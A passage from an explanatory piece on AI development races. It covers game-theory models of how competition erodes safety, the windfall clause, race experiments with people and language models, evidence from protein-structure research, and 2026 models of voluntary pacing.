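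chance of disaster = 1 − nμ ÷ [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. Call it Δ. When the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and that is also what it would then get on average from winning. By staying behind it gets (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

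If the leader took any more care than this, the second team would overtake it. A leader with a margin of 0.3 and e = 1 therefore accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster, even if both teams are extremely capable. The margin averages μ/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for two teams and 0.25 for five when μ is 1.5. When μ is at least e, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ [e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ [e(n + 1)μⁿ]

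The last term is there because safety can't go above 1, so a leader can't make use of a margin larger than e. These are the results for μ = 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the danger in every column. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce their enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects.

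### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In this model, the risk is never higher when teams don't know anyone's strength, including their own, than when each team knows only its own. A team that knows it has the greatest possible strength takes at most as much care as a team that doesn't know its strength, and weaker teams take less care than the strongest.

It is less clear whether keeping capabilities secret from rivals also helps. If each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which requires every team to be weak, whereas if teams know each other's capabilities, it comes from a close second, which can happen however capable they are. Secrecy is therefore much safer when capability matters a lot. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 8 percent with secrecy and 23 percent without it. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge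 can be safer, as in the bottom two rows of the table, where the difference is slight.

If this result held for real companies, it would be awkward for anyone who wants AI developers to publish what their models can do. But it depends heavily on the rule that the highest score wins for certain. A 2018 blog post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, called this a "cliff". At the edge of it, a team can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a sliver of safety, so the sliver is always worth giving up. In real research a slightly slower team sometimes gets lucky. The post showed that when winning is partly a matter of chance, a team should make a small cut only if

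(relative fall in its safety) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if its rival wins

For example, a team might be 80 percent safe and have a 50 percent chance of winning. Cutting safety to 76 percent is a relative fall of 5 percent. If the cut raises the chance of winning to 55 percent, a relative rise of 10 percent, the ratio of the fall to the rise is 0.5. The cut then benefits the team only if its loss from a rival's victory would be more than about half of what it expects from its own victory. If the cut raises the chance of winning only to 52 percent, the ratio is 1.25 and the cut never benefits the team, because its loss from a rival's victory can't exceed everything it expects from its own.

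Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, put luck into the full model, with two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. At m = 0 each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the 2013 one. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was high. In one example it became more dangerous at m = 6, where a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time. Below that, the states did better with public knowledge, because a state that could see it was far behind had little reason to take risks.

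They illustrated both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have calmed that race. By contrast, the public launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 made the Americans speed up by showing them that they were close behind. These cases fit the theory but are weak tests of it, because a state that builds more missiles is not necessarily building them less safely.

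For AI companies, the effect of publishing capabilities depends on how much a small lead is worth. If companies with slightly worse models still find plenty of customers, openness is probably the safer policy. The danger would be greatest near a breakthrough that could let the first company to reach it shut out the rest. Companies today can test each other's released models but often can't see what a rival is using internally, and Fudenberg and Koh include this gap in their model. Armstrong and colleagues admitted that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

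### When extra teams do no harm

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but not always. For example, when e is 0.5, μ is 1.5 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a third team adds no danger. With three teams, en is 1.5, which does not exceed μ, so all three still take full precautions. A fourth team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 25 percent.

With private knowledge, extra teams can make the race safer. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and five teams are much less likely than two to all be weak. A weak team takes more risk when it has more rivals, but at μ = 5 this effect is smaller. At μ = 3 it is larger, and five teams are twice as dangerous as two.

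Armstrong and colleagues still thought that merging teams was the most helpful way to change the number of teams, and that splitting them would be useful only in very specific situations. Allowing fewer AI companies would have drawbacks that the model leaves out, such as higher prices.

### What the model takes for granted

The model can't show whether the benefits of speed outweigh the danger, because it gives speed no value except as a way of beating rivals. If every team slows down equally, nobody in the model loses anything. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's later argument that delay leads to deaths would want to count those deaths against the gains of the common rule described above.

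For the same reason, a single team with no rivals would choose total safety, since it would give up nothing by doing so. All the danger in the model comes from competition because the model leaves out the money and time that even a real monopolist would spend on safety. The model therefore explains how rivalry could make companies careless, but it doesn't measure how much of their actual carelessness is due to rivalry.

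The payoffs count only what the teams themselves stand to lose. Suppose that a company's own success is worth 100 to it, a rival's success 20 and a disaster 0. The difference between winning and losing is 80, and the difference between success and disaster is 100, so e is 0.8. If a court could make the company pay so much that a disaster was worth −100 to it, the second difference would grow to 200 and e would fall to 0.4. With two teams, public knowledge and μ = 1.5, this lowers the chance of disaster from 44 percent to 24 percent. Liability could therefore make a race safer even if it didn't change what the winner earns, provided the company has enough money to pay.

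Other modellers doubt that a worse disaster would make racers more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players who each expect to suffer the same disaster whoever gets there first. Holding back doesn't protect either of them, so the disaster doesn't affect their decision whether to wait, and both race however terrible it would be. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a team can make its own victory safer by taking more care.

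The model assumes only one winner, but a low e can stand for a market in which second place also pays well. However, the losers in the model can't do any damage, whereas in reality several AI companies test and release powerful systems at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count toward safety too. With two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, the original rules give a 25 percent chance of disaster. If winner and loser contribute equally to safety and the higher score always wins, the new formula gives 62.5 percent, because each team controls only half of the danger and takes half as much care.

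In the model, care also always slows development, and at a fixed rate. Later papers have mostly kept this assumption, including *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), in which safety reduces capability. Yet some safety work makes a product better. Customers want an AI that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, so a company would work on both even in a fierce race. Competition would threaten the precautions that customers don't notice or don't pay for.

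In the model, luck determines each developer's capability, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) objects that developers buy much of it by paying for computing power and skilled staff. A company can therefore respond to a rival by spending more as well as by being less careful.

Finally, the teams all choose once, at the same time, and can't watch each other or retaliate. A real company might cut corners for years and become more careful as its systems grew more dangerous, or do the reverse. Later models, such as *To regulate or not* (2019), let developers interact repeatedly, and Fudenberg and Koh let them change speed as they go. In the 2016 journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman said their results would point the way to safer development if they held up in more realistic models, but the result about information has held up only in part.

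### Making the winner share

If enmity drives the race, one remedy is to make losing less painful. GovAI's *The Windfall Clause* proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes society). Lead author Cullen O'Keefe said in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause* that the phrase came from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The original aim was to spread the benefits of AI more fairly, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the promise to the 2013 model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and found that it could also make the race safer.

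Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let d measure how much a company dislikes seeing the money go to good causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the AI works, the winner gets 1 − τd. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) from the part its rival keeps and τ(1 − d) from the part its rival donates. The donated part is worth the same to both, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Measured against the winner's new payoff, enmity becomes

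e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd)

If two companies with e = 1 each promise to donate half the prize, and value the donations as much as their own profits, enmity falls to 0.5. With public knowledge and μ = 1.5, the chance of disaster then falls from 52 to 30 percent. If they value donations less, so that d is 0.4, enmity falls only to 0.625 and the chance of disaster to 36 percent. If they promise the whole prize, enmity is zero whenever d is below 1, and both take full precautions.

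A company can benefit from agreeing to give everything away. Without the clause, each of these two companies can expect only 0.24, because it loses half the time and disasters ruin many of its victories. With a full pledge, each can expect 1 − d, so joining is better as long as d is below 0.76. With five companies, joining is better as long as d is below 0.95. Bova and colleagues concluded that companies have the most to gain from the clause when the race is most dangerous.

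A company that already knows it is ahead would often still gain by joining the pledge. Suppose d is 0.4 and the pursuer is so close that the leader would accept a 50 percent chance of disaster. If all the companies pledge 62.5 percent of the prize, the pursuer no longer has enough reason to overtake, and the leader can take full precautions. The leader keeps less of the prize but is certain to get it, so its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A leader so far ahead that it is already taking full precautions would only lose by joining.

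In practice the companies would have to trust the promise. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company has to give up profits alone. But this lets a single company block the scheme by refusing. O'Keefe and his co-authors themselves worried that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore the courts. Some racers also want prestige or military power, which a winner would find much harder to share than money.

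The clause would also do little about competition for ordinary revenue. A company that rushes out an AI model to keep its customers this quarter isn't competing for a windfall, so a promise to donate one wouldn't slow it down. If the pledge covered ordinary profits too, companies would have less reason to invest. A formal model that treats capability as a matter of luck can't capture that effect.

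## How people and language models behave in race experiments

*To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han of Teesside University and three colleagues, models a race with many rounds, so developers can react to each other, unlike the teams in the 2013 model. Researchers have since had people and language models play a version of this race, so we can compare the theory with their behaviour.

### A race with many rounds

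Two developers race towards a final prize, and in every round each chooses to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer pays a cost c and moves one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves s steps (s > 1). Sales in each round are worth b, and the two developers share them in proportion to their speed.

An unsafe developer runs two risks. A setback may wipe out everything it has earned, with probability p if it is always unsafe and p/2 if it is unsafe half the time. Customers may also find out that it is unsafe, in which case it sells nothing that round and a safe rival takes the whole market.

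Han and colleagues didn't assume that the players work out the best strategy. They simulated a population of 100 players who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. A player copies another with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × the other's extra earnings))

where β measures how strongly players favour success. In the main simulations β was 0.1, so a player copied someone earning 10 more with a probability of 73 percent. Behaviour that pays off for individuals therefore spreads, even if it leaves the population poorer.

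When the final prize is close and much larger than the sales along the way, only the prize matters. Suppose it is worth 100 for each round that a safe race would last. Two safe players share it and get 50 each. Two unsafe players finish s times sooner, so each gets 50s, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, 1 − p. An unsafe player facing a safe one gets 100s × (1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing. If s is 1.5, these are the payoffs:

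| Chance of a setback (p) | Both safe | Safe alone | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Type of game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 | Deadlock | Unsafe play |
| 60% | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe play |
| 70% | 50 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 | Assurance game | Unsafe play |
| 80% | 50 | 0 | 30 | 15 | Assurance game | Safe play |

So one race can be any of the three games from the first section, depending on how likely a setback is. Two thresholds separate the cases. Both players are better off safe when 50 is more than 50s × (1 − p), which means

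p > 1 − 1/s

Safe play spreads when it earns more than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. A safe player's two payoffs add up to 50, and an unsafe player's to 150s × (1 − p), so the condition is

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though both players would earn more by being safe, so a rule that enforced safety would help them. Above 78 percent, they are safe without a rule. Below 33 percent, a rule would reduce their earnings, from 60 to 50 in the first row of the table. With more than two developers, a rule helps over a wider range, because one unsafe player can take the prize from all the safe ones.

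The opposite problem can arise when the prize is so distant that sales matter more. Suppose b is 4, c is 1, the chance of a setback is 20 percent, and customers find out about unsafe work half the time. Two safe players then earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe players earn 1.2 each. If only one player is safe, that player earns 1.8 and the unsafe one earns 0.96. Each does better by being safe whatever the other does, so both choose safety and earn less than if both had taken the risk. Han and colleagues concluded that in such cases governments should encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

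That conclusion measures welfare only by the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues also studied setbacks that hurt the other racers, but they left out harm to outsiders, which would strengthen the case for a rule, and the benefit to customers of getting AI sooner, which would weaken it. A regulator would also need to know p and how near the prize is, and nobody knows either for frontier AI.

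### What people did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Han turned the game into an experiment. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Each played the head of a company racing a stranger's company for "technological supremacy".

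Each round used the Deadlock payoffs from the first section, which ranged from 0.6 to 2.4. A safe choice moved the player one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could then lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

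Under these rules a tiny lead is very valuable. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a player who is unsafe only in the first round wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that player's chance of a setback is only 10 percent, so it can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if it had always been safe. At that risk level, losing can also earn more than winning. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who is safe once and unsafe from then on stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 units on average, while the winner averages 11.8.

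Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to be related to how often they were unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players were unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, with a difference between the groups of only 0.03 standard deviations. The gambles players chose didn't predict how often they were unsafe.

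The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, where players were unsafe 64 percent of the time. That is about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other two groups, which is usually considered a small to moderate effect. If risk made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twenty. The groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69 percent of this low-risk group, but 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent and 43 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 90 percent. When the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambles in regressions, they could no longer distinguish the effect of risk from chance.

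The researchers found clearer patterns in how players reacted to each other. The odds that a player would be unsafe (the chance of being unsafe divided by the chance of being safe) were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of being unsafe to about 70 percent. But some of this may come from differences between pairs. Among players who had just been safe themselves, the ratio is 1.8 in a more detailed regression. It falls to 1.3 when the analysis allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout, and a ratio that large would appear by luck about 6 percent of the time if there were no real effect.

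The result in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people unsafe, is weaker than it sounds. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent. That would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to 57 percent, and the rival gains a full step only by being unsafe in two more rounds than the player. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to an 80 percent increase in the odds. When the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis, the estimate fell to 27 percent and could easily be due to chance.

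After an unsafe round, the estimates reverse, and players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. Simpler regressions that average over all these situations show no sign that players who were behind took more risks. Position also depends partly on earlier choices, because unsafe players move faster and so tend to be ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and acknowledged that the patterns don't establish cause and effect. A new experiment would have to test the effect of falling behind directly, for example by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

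The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology alone, with the same pay for speed. The data do suggest that players paid more attention to their opponent's last move than to the risk shown on screen in every round.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. Five were small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against copies of itself.

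Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models were unsafe between 73 and 83 percent of the time. A researcher who used one model as a substitute for human subjects could therefore conclude that racers are mostly careful or mostly reckless, depending on the model.

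The models also differed in how they responded to danger. The first row below gives the choices of simulated players who copy success, as Pham and colleagues reconstructed them. The human figures start at the second round. The language model figures cover whole races and are each based on 20 players.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
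| Simulated players | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The theory predicts that players will switch suddenly to safe choices when the risk is high, but people didn't. Fernández Domingos and Han's simulated players came close to the human results only when they copied success very weakly and often picked a strategy at random. The Gemini models made safer choices as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models' choices hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sudden switch, choosing the unsafe option in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest.

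Players who are unsafe equally often can still play very differently. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost exactly as often as people, but its opponent's last move did little to predict its next one, whereas for people that was by far the best predictor. Only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly shared the human pattern. Pham and colleagues also grouped the players' first five rounds by their sequence of moves and found 11 types, though about 13 percent of the records, including just over half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of them. People appeared in every type, while all of Claude Opus 5's races and 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into the same two, both of which began with both players being safe. Some of this difference may come from the set-up, since people met many kinds of opponents and each model met only itself. A model that is cautious with its own copy might behave differently against a reckless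 rival.

Instructions affected the models' choices far more than personality affected people's. Pham and colleagues gave models one of six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from cautious to risk-loving. In the models they tested this way, the boldest description raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points compared with the most cautious one, so a single sentence in the instructions could outweigh everything else in the game.

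Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. The payoffs per round also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

The models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's choices if P meant safe, but not if Q did. They didn't give this test to the seven models in the comparison. Those models may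 well understand the game better, but we can't tell from their choices alone whether they were weighing the odds or reacting to the word "unsafe".

### Scientists racing to publish

Experiments with small stakes are more convincing if people behave the same way in their own work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who compete to be first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which can help in designing drugs. Hill and Stein showed in another paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), that teams who lose such a race still get substantial credit, but they receive 21 percent fewer citations and are less likely to publish in a top journal.

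This field suits the question because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records when scientists worked on each structure and how good the result was. One of the archive's quality measures is resolution, the level of detail the experimental data can reveal. Researchers can't manipulate it, and it doesn't depend on how important the protein is.

Hill and Stein estimated how attractive each project had looked at the start. They predicted how many citations the structure would receive, using facts known at the time, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Projects at the 90th percentile of this ranking were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be in a race with another team than projects at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows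 a bell curve, a drop of that size would take a project from the middle of the field to below about three quarters of it.

Even among the attractive projects, only about one in ten turned out to be in a race, which seems too few to explain such a large drop in quality. But scientists in this field can't see how far their rivals have got, and can't always tell whether they have any, so they may rush in case someone is ahead of them, even when nobody is.

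Adjusting for the proteins' complexity barely changed the result, which suggests that the cause isn't just that important proteins are harder to study. In an earlier draft of the paper, Hill and Stein (2024) also compared human proteins, which attract more competition, with proteins from other organisms. The human proteins were slightly less complex on average, yet the structures determined for them were more than 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality.

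The most useful comparison is with structural genomics groups, government-funded scientists who had less reason to race because their job is to cover many kinds of protein. Only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in journals, compared with over 80 percent of other scientists' structures. Hill and Stein found that quality fell less steeply with importance in these groups, though it should have fallen just as steeply if difficulty explained the results. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences, randomly varying how competitive an imagined project was. Researchers who thought the project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

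This is stronger evidence that competition reduces care than anything in the race games, because it includes people doing similar work under less pressure. But the scientists weren't assigned to the groups at random, and those who care less about publishing first may choose jobs where it matters less.

The damage was mostly money and effort. Other teams usually returned to the important proteins and recovered most of the lost quality, but improving a structure nearly always requires a whole new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimated that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on such improvements since 1971. Having the first team take its time would have been cheaper, though that saving has to be weighed against whatever other researchers gained from having a rough structure two months sooner.

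### From players and scientists to companies

None of these studies observed an AI company. The people in the race game were anonymous, had two minutes for each decision and played for a few pounds. A company takes months over a release, and engineers, lawyers and directors can all object to it. The delay and the objections may prevent the quick, careless choices that individuals make. But directors also answer to investors who watch the company's rivals, which may increase the pressure to race. An experiment with individuals can't show which effect is larger.

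The game also left out legal liability, so nobody could sue an unsafe winner, and a winner who had a setback lost only the winnings. When victims can claim damages, lawyers have reason to argue for more testing. Players also knew the exact chance of a setback and mostly failed to respond to it. AI companies have to estimate their own risk, and people who want to release a product can easily persuade themselves that an uncertain danger is small.

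The protein study is most useful for what it shows about reputation. Players in the game met a stranger once and had no reputation to lose. The scientists signed their work, and anyone could look up its quality in a public archive, but they still rushed. Reputation seems to be weak protection against rushing when a profession rewards being first more than being thorough. Companies might guard their reputations more closely if a single public failure could drive away their customers.

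The example of the structural genomics groups suggests that employers can change this by changing what they reward. An AI company could, for example, base its safety staff's pay on the problems they find rather than on launch dates. But the structural genomics groups received public money whether or not they came first, while an AI company has to compete with rivals for its income.

A loss of 0.7 standard deviations in the quality of a protein structure has no equivalent in the testing of AI models, so the figure can't be applied to AI companies. A second team also can't repair a catastrophe the way it can repair a poor structure. To measure how much competition reduces the care AI companies take, researchers would need to know what each company tested before a launch, how long the testing took, and whether the company shortened it when a rival was about to release something.

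## When rival companies would slow down by themselves: two models from 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies endorsed pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Economists reached different answers about whether competing companies would do this without a law. Fudenberg and Koh, at MIT and Columbia, found conditions under which two companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. Gan, at Texas A&M University, found that companies would keep racing unless a rule bound them all. Much of the difference comes from what each model assumes about whether a company can see its rival speed up and respond in time.

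### A safety threshold that moves

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A company's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the capability frontier is the capability of whichever company is ahead. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

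No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk either stays constant or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever was ahead. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

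When a company races, its own profit grows at a rate α and its rival's shrinks at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. The model assumes that development costs nothing and that the companies can't influence how fast safety improves.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, safety advances half as fast as a racing company (g = 0.5), and companies discount future profits at 15 percent a year. For simplicity, let the hazard be the same everywhere above the threshold. A company that now earns 1 a year is worth

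1 ÷ (discount rate − profit growth + hazard)

If both companies race, profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace, so that the frontier stays exactly on the threshold, profits grow by 5 percent and there is no danger. If the leader paces while its rival races, the leader's profit doesn't grow, but nobody is in danger until the rival catches up.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival races | What can last |
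|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 6% | 10 | 9.1 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | 6.7 | Pacing |

At 3 percent, both companies are better off racing, as in the Deadlock game described earlier. At 6 percent, both would prefer to pace, but a leader whose rival races does better by racing too, because it gets 9.1 instead of 6.7. Mutual racing and mutual pacing are then both equilibria, as in the assurance game, and the result depends on what the companies expect of each other. At 12 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a race in which neither company ever slows down is no longer an equilibrium.

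The boundaries between the three regions are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

which are 5 and 10 percent in the example. The first is the profit growth each company gives up when both slow down, and the second is what a company gives up when it slows down alone. So companies can pace together if the hazard is at least as large as the growth they would both lose. If the hazard changes with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.

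Each company sees at once when the other speeds up and can do the same, so a company that breaks away gets the payoff of a race rather than a long period of racing alone. The companies therefore don't face a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh proved a similar result for many other kinds of profit function. As long as the hazard stays at or below the upper boundary and both companies prefer pacing to a permanent race, they can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops.

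### How much danger it takes

These companies hold back only when the danger is considerable. In the example, they would race at a hazard of 4.9 percent a year, which means an almost 40 percent chance of disaster over ten years. People outside the companies might want them to slow down at a much lower risk, but only lost profits count in the model. Fudenberg and Koh's result is therefore a weak argument for letting the companies set the pace, even where it predicts restraint.

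Fast-growing companies give up more by slowing down. If racing added 50 percentage points a year to both companies' growth, they would slow down by themselves only if the hazard were above 0.5 a year, or about a 39 percent chance of disaster within twelve months. The model assumes that the extra growth lasts forever, so a company that expects its boom to end would slow down at a lower hazard.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing more likely, because companies that keep to the threshold give up less growth when it rises quickly. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the boundaries fall to 2.5 and 5 percent, and a hazard of 6 percent is enough to rule out permanent racing. A government could therefore slow the race by paying for safety research, without limiting anyone's speed, provided the research worked and the companies knew it did.

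But if the hazard starts at zero and rises as companies get further ahead of the threshold, they may still race even when safety progress is very fast, because they then get only slightly ahead and face little danger. Patience helps restrain racing in this case, because more patient companies give more weight to the larger hazards they would meet later.

It also matters when companies start to slow down. Suppose they are level with each other but already above the threshold, and the hazard is 6 percent. They would have to pause for W years while safety caught up, earning steady profits but still in danger. A company that earns 1 a year is then worth

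(1 − e^(−0.21W)) ÷ 0.21 + 10 × e^(−0.21W)

Here 0.21 is the discount rate plus the hazard, and 10 is the value of pacing once safety arrives. The expression exceeds the 9.1 from racing only if W is less than about 11 months. If safety is further behind, the companies keep racing, even though they would have been willing to pace if they had started earlier.

Fudenberg and Koh found that a wider gap never makes the leader more willing to wait, because it has more to lose by letting its rival catch up. In the 2013 model, a leader with a larger margin took more care, since it could do so and still win. The results differ because taking care in the 2013 model meant giving up some of the lead to make one's own system safer, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model it means stopping until the lead is gone.

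Cooperation between companies isn't always safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh described an equilibrium in which the companies take turns developing above the threshold. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they expose everyone to more danger. This equilibrium requires a company's profits to grow faster during its own turn than the discount rate and the hazard combined.

### When rivals can't see inside

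So far each company has always known its rival's capability. Since real companies often can't see which models their rivals use internally, Fudenberg and Koh added a delay, L, between building a model and deploying it. During the delay, the rival can't see the model, which earns no money and causes no danger.

A company that starts racing in secret can build for L years before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − g) × L, which it keeps even if its rival races from that moment on. At a hazard of 6 percent in the example, a company that breaks away in this manner is worth

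16.7 − 7.6 × e^(−0.06L)

measured from when its first secret model goes on sale. If L is zero, this is the 9.1 from an open race. It reaches 10, the value of pacing, when L is about 2.1 years, and with any longer delay the agreement collapses.

The two-year limit depends on the slow growth in the example. If every rate were ten times as high, the longest tolerable delay would be about two and a half months. Companies can sustain pacing despite any delay if the effective hazard is at or above the upper boundary, but if it is below the lower boundary, they can't sustain pacing however well they see each other.

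Fudenberg and Koh concluded that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, track their internal progress. Public knowledge could be dangerous in the 2013 model because each team chose once and couldn't react. Companies that can react have more to gain from openness, because it lets them catch a rival that breaks away.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In its model, companies decide when to stop for good, and the danger disappears once all of them have stopped. If each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, the frontier can go further and the risk of ruin rises. Delay is also dangerous in the other model, where it is a delay in discovering that a rival is secretly racing.

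### One more month of delay

Gan's model covers a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate the programming work in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company spends a fixed 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and divides the rest between capabilities research and serving customers. It chooses this split once and keeps to it.

Delay gives safety researchers more time, and in Gan's main scenario each extra month of their work removes about 8 percent of the hazard still ahead. But it also means spending longer with models that are already dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. If V is 1 percent, a month's delay lowers the total hazard by 0.01. In the main scenario, V is higher when companies are moving fast.

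Under a common rule, all N companies delay together. Each month of delay reduces the hazard by V, but it also postpones their profits by a month, which costs the monthly discount rate, r. One of them still wins the prize of commercial leadership, and each has the same chance as before. The companies as a group should therefore accept another month as long as

V ≥ r

A racing company that delays alone makes a different calculation.

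1. It makes only its own models safer. They account for 1/N of the industry's danger, so it gains V/N.
2. It receives its profits a month later, which costs r.
3. It is less likely to win the prize. Let κ measure how much arriving early matters. When all companies are level, a month's delay reduces a company's chance of winning by a fraction κ(N − 1)/N. Only part of its expected value, π, depends on winning, so this costs it κ(N − 1)π/N.

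The company accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

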